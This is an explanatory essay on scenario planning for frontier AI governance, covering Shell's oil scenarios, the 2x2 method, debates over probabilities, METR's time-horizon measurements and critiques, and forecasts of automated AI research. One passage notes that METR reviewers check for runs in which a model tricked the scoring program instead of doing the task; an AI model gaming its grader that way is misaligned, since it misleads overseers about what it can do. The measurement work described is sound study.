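# Scenario methods for frontier AI governance when the underlying trend is disputed

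## What scenario methods are and where they come from

Scenario methods are ways of planning in which people describe several contrasting futures and check how a proposed decision would fare in each. Military analysts in the United States developed them in the 1950s, large companies adopted them from the late 1960s, and governments now apply them to subjects from energy supply to artificial intelligence.

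The practical problem for AI policy is that rules written today will also apply to future systems, and experts disagree about how capable those will be. Some expect them to be slightly better than today's, while others expect them to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. A requirement that a person check every important output, for example, is a small burden if systems improve slightly, but may be impossible to meet if they work faster and better than any checker.

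Policymakers cannot count on experts reaching agreement. Convergence Analysis, a research group that argues for scenario planning in AI governance, cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave practised forecasters and subject specialists incentives to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction from AI. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely. The tournament predates current AI systems, so its estimates are of little use now, but the failure to converge is still relevant.

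### Forecast, baseline and scenario

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached. A baseline is the future people expect if present trends continue. Analysts usually produce one by trend extrapolation, which means projecting a measured past rate of change forward. A scenario is a structured account of one plausible future that people use to test plans, not to predict what will happen.

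Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems can now complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and that this length has doubled every six months. The baseline assumes the doubling continues, so in two years the tasks reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. "There is a 60% chance that AI will manage three-week tasks within two years" is a forecast, and events will count for or against whoever made it. In a scenario, the doubling might stop next year because companies cannot get enough electricity for larger data centres. They compete on price instead, and within two years every small firm runs a system about as good as today's best. A regulator that had prepared to supervise five large developers now faces fifty thousand businesses. The scenario is useful if it exposes a weakness in the regulator's plan, even if nobody thinks it likely.

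Anyone who doubts the underlying trend will regard the baseline as one more scenario, and perhaps a weak one, even though it looks like a neutral starting point for the others. Shell, the oil company most closely associated with scenario planning, ran into this difficulty early.

### From nuclear war to oil

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the method to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and said it was not a predictive device. Its main use was to counter "carry-over"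 thinking, the habit of picturing the future as a continuation of the present, even when one knows that things will change. Kahn answered the complaint that such stories were paranoid by arguing that planners are responsible for what can go wrong and so must study it.

Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell brought the method into business and changed the meaning of "scenario." Kahn had used the word for a path from the present onward, while Wilson and Wack used it for an alternative state of the world at some later date, regardless of the steps that led there. Both senses are still used in AI policy, where some authors describe the world of 2030 and others describe the years leading up to it.

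*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the Shell scenario archive in Oxford, dates the company's first exercise to 1967, when Wack and a colleague went to Kahn's Hudson Institute to test the idea that growth could go on forever. The participants came away with a "standard" world of free trade and expansion, and a contrasting "world of internal contradictions", in which producer countries restricted the oil supply for political reasons and Western governments turned to regulation.

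Shell's ordinary planning system, meanwhile, assumed something close to the standard world, with the next six years bringing more of the same. When Shell's planners drew up an exploratory set of four scenarios in the early 1970s, they called one of them "surprise-free", and Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, admits that they took it almost unchanged from the old system. It matched what most managers believed. Yet well before any embargo, Shell's own researchers had contested this baseline in long-range studies, which concluded that the buyers' market in oil would become a sellers' market, that spare capacity would almost disappear, and that Gulf producers would limit output to make their one valuable resource last.

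Wack kept the surprise-free future in the set anyway, because managers who see only unfamiliar futures tend to reject the whole set. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of Wack, describes another purpose, which was to show how fragile current assumptions are. The planners did this in September 1972 by listing what a continued plentiful supply of oil would require, and they called the result the "three miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to make very large finds in every oil province at once. Producer countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted and bank money they could not spend, while inflation eroded it. And there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would remain to meet it. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient finds at 30% for each province; if three provinces were independent, the chance of sufficient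 finds in all of them would be below 3%. The same test can be applied equally well to any disputed trend or to a predicted break in one.

By 1973 Shell's planners had made the disruption part of the surprise-free scenario. Continued growth appeared only in two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and fifteen years and so measured how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

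In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab states imposed an oil embargo, and oil prices jumped. The record suggests that Shell was only partly prepared, although Shell (2024) maintains that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". The 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, at a scheduled renegotiation of prices, and Wack concedes that in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Only the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a BP study that also foresaw supply constraints imposed by OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. It also argues that Shell used its scenarios to influence others, warning Western governments about OPEC and presenting the oil companies as guardians of a common good. Regulators who receive scenarios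 from AI companies have reason to consider whether those scenarios are also meant to influence them.

### What counts as a good scenario

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) draws from the planning literature the five criteria that analysts usually apply to scenarios. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It is internally consistent if its parts can all be true together. A scenario fails this test if a collapsed cartel enforces an embargo, or if anyone can run the most capable AI on a laptop while governments control it by counting chips in data centres. A scenario is relevant if it bears on the decision its audience faces, and challenging if it contradicts the audience's conventional expectations. The fifth criterion is that the scenarios in a set differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case.

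Requiring scenarios to be plausible tends to make them less challenging. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, point out that a group decides what is "plausible" by negotiating what its members find broadly reasonable, so they are most likely to reject a future that unsettles all of them. Kahn valued plausibility but warned planners against considering only the most conventional or probable behaviour, because history often takes turns that most observers would have rejected beforehand.

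A set of scenarios can also meet the formal requirements and still be useless. Wack judged that Shell's four exploratory scenarios covered a wide span of futures and that each was consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, still find little research on how to recognise scenario quality in advance.

### Two factors, four futures

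The simplest way to build a set is to cross two uncertain factors. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, set out the usual steps. A group lists the forces that could shape the outcome, gathers them into clusters, and names two extreme but possible outcomes for each cluster. It then ranks the clusters by impact and by uncertainty. Those that rank high on both are the critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose future value is unknown. The group takes the top two as the axes of a square and writes a story for each quarter. An invented example for AI might look like this:

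| | A few companies control the most capable systems | Anyone can download the most capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | A mature industry with few suppliers; competition law matters most | Cheap, familiar tools everywhere; the regulator's problem is the volume of small misuse |
| Progress continues | A handful of firms hold abilities that governments lack | Dangerous abilities spread faster than any regulator can trace them |

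Researchers often call the 2×2 method the "standard" approach, although *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) shows that practitioners interpret it in quite different ways. The British government teaches it to officials through a workshop worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), which notes that other methods exist. A group can learn the method quickly, and it produces only four futures, few enough for a minister to remember.

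The square's four stories cover few of the possible combinations of factors. Ten factors with two possible values each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The square fixes two of the factors and leaves eight open, so each quarter contains 256 combinations, and its story describes one of them. Convergence Analysis cites a study of European competition law whose factors yield 486 combinations, and another AI study whose fourteen factors yield 15,116,544. The competition-law researchers handled the number of combinations by examining most of the factors separately, but that hides interactions between them. For example, someone may prefer advanced AI to arrive late, but prefer an early arrival if making it safe turns out to be easy.

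Roth and colleagues object to how the standard procedure handles additional factors. If the two axes prove to depend on each other, the group merges them and uses a third factor as the new second axis, so the three factors never vary separately. They also find that the axes themselves leave out possible futures. In one published matrix on digital technology, an axis runs from laissez-faire policy to an active state that builds new systems, which leaves out a socialist command economy. An AI axis running from "the United States leads" to "China leads" would likewise omit a world in which neither does. Roth and colleagues propose turning each of the four labels at the ends of the axes into a separate yes-or-no question, which gives sixteen combinations instead of four. They conclude that standard practice systematically omits scenarios that could be critical.

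More combinations of uncertainties do not by themselves make better plans. Wack's earliest experiment, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the oil regime would be liberalised or stay unchanged. Detailing all four futures would have nearly quadrupled the planners' work, and the combinations produced only obvious and conflicting advice. The exercise began to be useful when the planners studied how the uncertainties interacted and found that some outcomes were already settled, much as heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

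Wack later advised using no more than four scenarios, and ideally three, with one surprise-free scenario and two that describe different worlds. Three scenarios that vary along a single dimension are a mistake, because managers pick the middle one as the most likely. Regulators may be tempted to do the same with a set labelled slow, medium and fast AI progress. The hard part is therefore choosing a few futures well from a very large number. Morphological analysis narrows the number by listing every combination of the factors' values and discarding those that contradict themselves.

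### Who proposes the futures

Anyone may propose a future, but the participants in a scenario exercise usually choose which ones to consider. In a public exercise, the participants are the stakeholders whom the organisers consult, including officials, companies, experts and members of the public. Corporate exercises draw on a narrower group. Wright and colleagues describe the usual team as an outside facilitator and managers from one organisation who have similar views of the world.

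Such groups tend to propose futures close to what they already expect. In *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Kahn observed that people typically adopt a narrow theory and fit everything they can into it. Abdelwahed and colleagues add that people anchor on whichever assumption came up first. Junior members may keep quiet about ideas their seniors would dislike, and a group that must agree on its list will drop a future that only one member believes in. Chermack and Coons, whom Roth and colleagues quote, call the result "an exercise in regression toward the mean". Their judgement is based on practice, not measurement. The evidence on whether scenario exercises correct such biases is mixed.

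Some facilitators respond by inviting outsiders with unconventional but well-informed views, whom practitioners call "remarkable people". The analysts running the exercise can also use reasoning or systematic combination to add futures that no stakeholder had proposed, known as analyst-generated scenarios.

In Shell's disruption scenario, for example, Wack's planners asked how much oil each producer country had and how much income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves and few uses for more money, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so none had a motive to pump as much as Shell's plans assumed. This contradicted the outlook of Shell's managers, which Wack sums up as exploring, drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers.

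Decision-makers may not act on scenarios that other people wrote. Shell's managers listened to theirs with interest, but most of the organisation carried on as before. Analysts also bring their own expectations, and even a mechanical combination of factors depends on which factors someone chose, so it is worth recording who put each future into a set.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Practitioners have argued since the 1970s over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Wilson's team at General Electric assigned them by intuition, while Wack's team at Shell refused because numbers would make the scenarios look like the forecasts Wack wanted to replace. According to Millett, Wack's followers also objected that a percentage suggests precision nobody has, that the least likely future may be the most dangerous, and that teams that can agree on what is plausible rarely agree on how probable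 it is.

Wright and colleagues set out the best argument on this side, which comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Probabilities must add up to one, so assigning them requires a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has for a unique event. Suppose an analyst gives three AI futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a colleague then thinks of a fourth. Any probability given to the fourth has to come from the other three, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Shackle proposed instead grading each future by how hard it is to believe. Adding a new future then need not change the grades of the others.

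Millett argues for assigning probabilities because teams and executives told to treat all scenarios as equal still drift towards the ones they find interesting, which often reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Asking them for a number makes them give reasons that colleagues can challenge, and they can revise the number as events unfold. At the Battelle research institute, Millett worked with software that took up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes and a starting probability for each outcome. Experts estimated how each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others, and the program adjusted the probabilities accordingly. Millett draws on more than a hundred such projects, but they were not a controlled comparison, and Millett has a professional stake in the method. Wack's own practice still gives some support to Millett's case, since Wack called the disruption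 scenarios the most likely and used the exploration staff's 30% to discredit the three miracles.

A regulator with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for every scenario. Convergence Analysis points out that when no strategy works in all of them, someone has to decide which are more likely. Millett is right that it is better to state this judgement than to leave it unstated. But a probability for a whole narrative is of little use to a regulator. Each added detail can only lower the narrative's probability, yet detail tends to make a story feel more likely, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified. It is more useful to give a probability for one observable claim within the narrative, such as that a company will train a model above a given size by a given date, because that claim can be checked against events.

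Parties to a decision face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on what those outcomes are. Analysts can then look for a robust decision, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

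## The disputed trend: how fast frontier AI is improving

To draw a baseline for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, analysts need a measured rate of progress to project. Many take it from a chart kept by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests such systems. The chart shows each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts can express the growth as a doubling time. Critics dispute the doubling time, the tasks used to measure it and the conclusions forecasters draw from it.

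### From human task times to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the answer is right. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For example, if two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

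An AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and one way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. If k is 1, it is a quarter of h, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

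The horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the model works on it, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

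The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a year, the doubling time is 1/b years. For example, METR's January 2026 estimates give 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings in 32 months, so each doubling took about five months. METR's line, which also uses the leading models in between, gives a somewhat shorter doubling time.

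### How the estimate has moved

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the new suite gave a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old suite. When METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for earlier models, the long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months (196 days). For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

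The choice of tasks changed the estimate by about a fifth, and the choice of starting year by more than half. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is faster than the 131 days that METR measured from 2023 onward but slower than the 89 days from 2024 onward, so the new figure alone does not show that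 progress has sped up again.

The differences matter to anyone planning a few years ahead. The last column below projects each rate forward two years from a horizon of one 40-hour week, counting 167 working hours to the month.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 3 working months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 7-fold | 11 working months |
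| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10-fold | 2 working years |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 17-fold | 6 working years |

*METR Time Horizons*, an early reading of the January figures, also put the pace at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. The post argued that growth would slow once this training took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

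### When a model outgrows the test

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimating where a logistic curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes, and Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. With so few failures on long tasks, a curve that crosses 50% at six hours fits almost as well as one that crosses at sixty.

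The long tasks are also the weakest part of the data. When METR enlarged the suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the rest. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. The November update added longer tasks.

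Noise of this kind does not mean that progress is slower than it looks. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, and the horizon reported in November, a working week, is close to 40 hours.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizon more than the doubling time. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,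 while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

ErnestScribbler acknowledges a gap in the check. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would change the slope of the trend line. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors at METR, reports a colleague's similar worry that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The doubling time is therefore robust to errors that affect all tasks equally, but less robust to errors in the long tasks, which determine the latest and most disputed part of the trend.

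### Several curves through the same points

METR has defended its choice of an exponential curve. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. For the trend itself, it also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off at some maximum, because the data showed no slowing. But METR notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and that small differences in the data can give very different ceilings. The good fit so far is therefore weak evidence that growth will not level off later.

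An invented example shows how fast such curves separate. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. In six months, the horizon is 127 hours if every doubling takes the same time, 133 if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 123 if each takes 10% more. Current measurements could not distinguish these three values. After two years, the horizon is about 4,100 hours if doubling times stay constant and 1,600 if they lengthen, but 55,000 hours, or about 27 working years, if they shorten. With shortening doubling times, the horizon passes every finite length within 36 months.

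Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth in the horizon will eventually speed up, because an AI able to do anything a person can do would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how sharply it would speed up. Kwa observes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the parameter that controls this can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

The scale itself may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and thirty minutes, and elsewhere rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold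 increases. Leading models' time horizons passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the growth in those years took less real improvement than the chart suggests, and by the same reasoning the later doublings took more.

### Tasks that a program can mark

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and most jobs have neither. This difference matters more than it would in an exam for humans, because AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the decisive long tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, both of which OpenAI has said it targets in training. The horizon can therefore grow faster on these tasks than on other work even if nobody cheats. Kwa accepts that it is hard to write gradable tasks that do not overstate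 real-world performance to some degree.

Some of METR's own findings support the objection. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The professionals METR times are new to each task, so a "two-hour" task resembles two hours' work by a new hire, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

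METR replies that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons themselves differed greatly in length. According to Kwa, horizons for using a computer through its visual display were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models interpreted images poorly. These findings counter the objection that the growth is an accident of the software tasks. Most tasks in the other fields could also be graded, however, so the findings do not settle whether horizons grow similarly for work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction.

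In its November update, METR tried to find out by asking models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. On the test-design tasks, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". So judgement is improving as well, though two ratings a year apart are too few to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

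Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar result when it gave six models tasks that its own staff do, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### Naam's comparison with company data

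The most quantitative attack on the chart comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on real work inside the companies. Naam compared the task length at which the models succeed 80% of the time with the length METR's trend implies for the same models. The trend gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compared the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading edge of AI on 1 September 2026. Naam puts this estimate at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes.

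The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare like with like. But in both comparisons, Naam derived the longer horizons by converting scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure them. The conversion adds error, and 26.7 hours is in the range where METR still called its own measurements unreliable as late as the summer.

Naam lists three objections from critics: that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a great deal. If a quarter of employees' requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing files or a goal nobody can reach, then even the shortest tasks succeed less than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon falls towards zero however capable the model is. Kwa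 had described the same effect in METR's data, where a few broken tasks would make a 99% horizon meaningless. A 50% horizon would be less vulnerable. On the other hand, unclear requests and missing files are part of real work, and an employer cares whether the job gets done.

Newsroom America mentions a blog post from that week in which OpenAI acknowledged the gap, reporting that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. A 33-fold difference is also within the range METR had already found between kinds of work. At 3.6 months per doubling, 33-fold is about five doublings. If real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, it lags the chart by about a year and a half, which is a short delay for a regulator writing rules that will last a decade.

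Naam's claim about growth would matter more, if true. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If so, the lag gets longer every month. But this rests on four months of data from one company, whose employees may well give the models harder work as they improve. Another year of data, from several companies and on a fixed set of tasks, would be far more informative.

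### Is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

Progress could also speed up through automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of this, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

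Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations for the drop are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

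Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the dispute.

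Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old pace. The scores METR included for unreleased models are inconsistent with that account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with other lines and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the points well. A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look alike for a few months, but only a lasting acceleration justifies a steeper baseline.

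Anthropic had published its own estimate in an August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, while the private one gave a central estimate of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models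 were low.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. An index built from benchmarks has the same weakness as METR's time horizon, and doubling the pace on checkable tasks may help less with the parts of research that depend on judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a new Epoch test and answers no.

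METR has begun to test the effect on researchers more directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment rules out better researchers choosing the better model as an explanation. However, the task had a number to optimise, so the result may not apply to research without one. The 1.8 figure also compares two AI models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

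### What forecasters conclude

The Anthropic assessment changed some forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. They infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

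Other forecasts are later. In February 2026 Kwa published a simpler model, listed among METR's notes, that put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032. It predates METR's assessment, so it may be out of date. Most forecasts of earlier dates rely on that assessment, and several of the AI Futures Project's methods also extend recent trends in Anthropic's own data, including its staff's reports of how much AI helps them. Because the methods share evidence, their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker confirmation than it would be if each used separate evidence. Naam, looking at data from OpenAI and Google, thinks such extrapolations are badly misleading.

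Forecasters can also agree on when AI will automate AI research and still disagree about what follows. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. With computing power held fixed, progress speeds up by itself only if the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation is closer and moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

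### Data, measure and implications

A scenario team needs to know which of these disagreements it is dealing with, because they call for different scenarios.

Some of the disagreements are about data, namely whether the doubling time is 131 days or 3.6 months, how long the longest tasks take, and what Anthropic removed from METR's report. More human timings or fewer redactions would narrow them. For these disagreements, testing one plan at several speeds is more useful than writing slow, medium and fast scenarios, the kind of set Wack warned against. If a law takes two years to pass, the systems it covers will by then have horizons 13 times as long as today's at the long-run rate, and about 100 times as long at the November rate. A rule that works only at the slower rate needs a way to be amended quickly.

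More timing data would not settle the disagreement about the measure, because people can accept every number on METR's chart and still doubt that it describes ordinary work. This calls for scenarios that differ in kind. In one, AI does almost any task that a program can grade, while people still have to choose the goals and judge the results. Software becomes cheap, and the regulator is short of people who can tell whether a safety test means anything. In another, AI's judgement improves along the same path a year or two later, and human review turns out to be a temporary solution.

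People who accept both the data and the measure can still disagree about what they imply. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, research may keep accelerating as each advance speeds up the next, until one company's systems are far ahead of everyone else's. Or a shortage of computing power may hold progress at the new pace. Extrapolating the trend cannot show which will happen, so a team has to write both scenarios and explain the break from the trend in each.

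## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) turns the disputed trend into four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the paper on 3 February 2026, with evidence up to October 2025. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues give no probabilities because they think the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four.

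A set of scenarios that runs from slow to fast is close to what Wack warned against, because readers tend to pick the middle one. The OECD's own experts raised a related objection before the scenarios were written.

### How the range got wider than the experts' expectations

In March 2025 the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures met online to discuss a plan for the scenarios. According to the OECD's summary of the meeting, the organisers had already chosen four levels of AI progress: plateau, incremental advance, substantial advance and transformative advance. Participants agreed that these covered the plausible range. But several complained that the levels formed a largely linear progression, and that the future would also depend on how reliable AI systems are, how widely people adopt them and whether a few companies control the best ones. Others replied that a scenario exercise has to limit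 its variables so that the results can be compared. The group settled on describing technical capabilities first and leaving the social and political context for later work. It also questioned the plan's target year of 2035, which was then changed to 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues then interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute; none came from an AI company. The researchers asked eight questions, which covered what the experts expected by 2030, what they thought AI would still fail at, and when, if ever, it would outperform people at most things, but they did not ask the experts to propose future scenarios.

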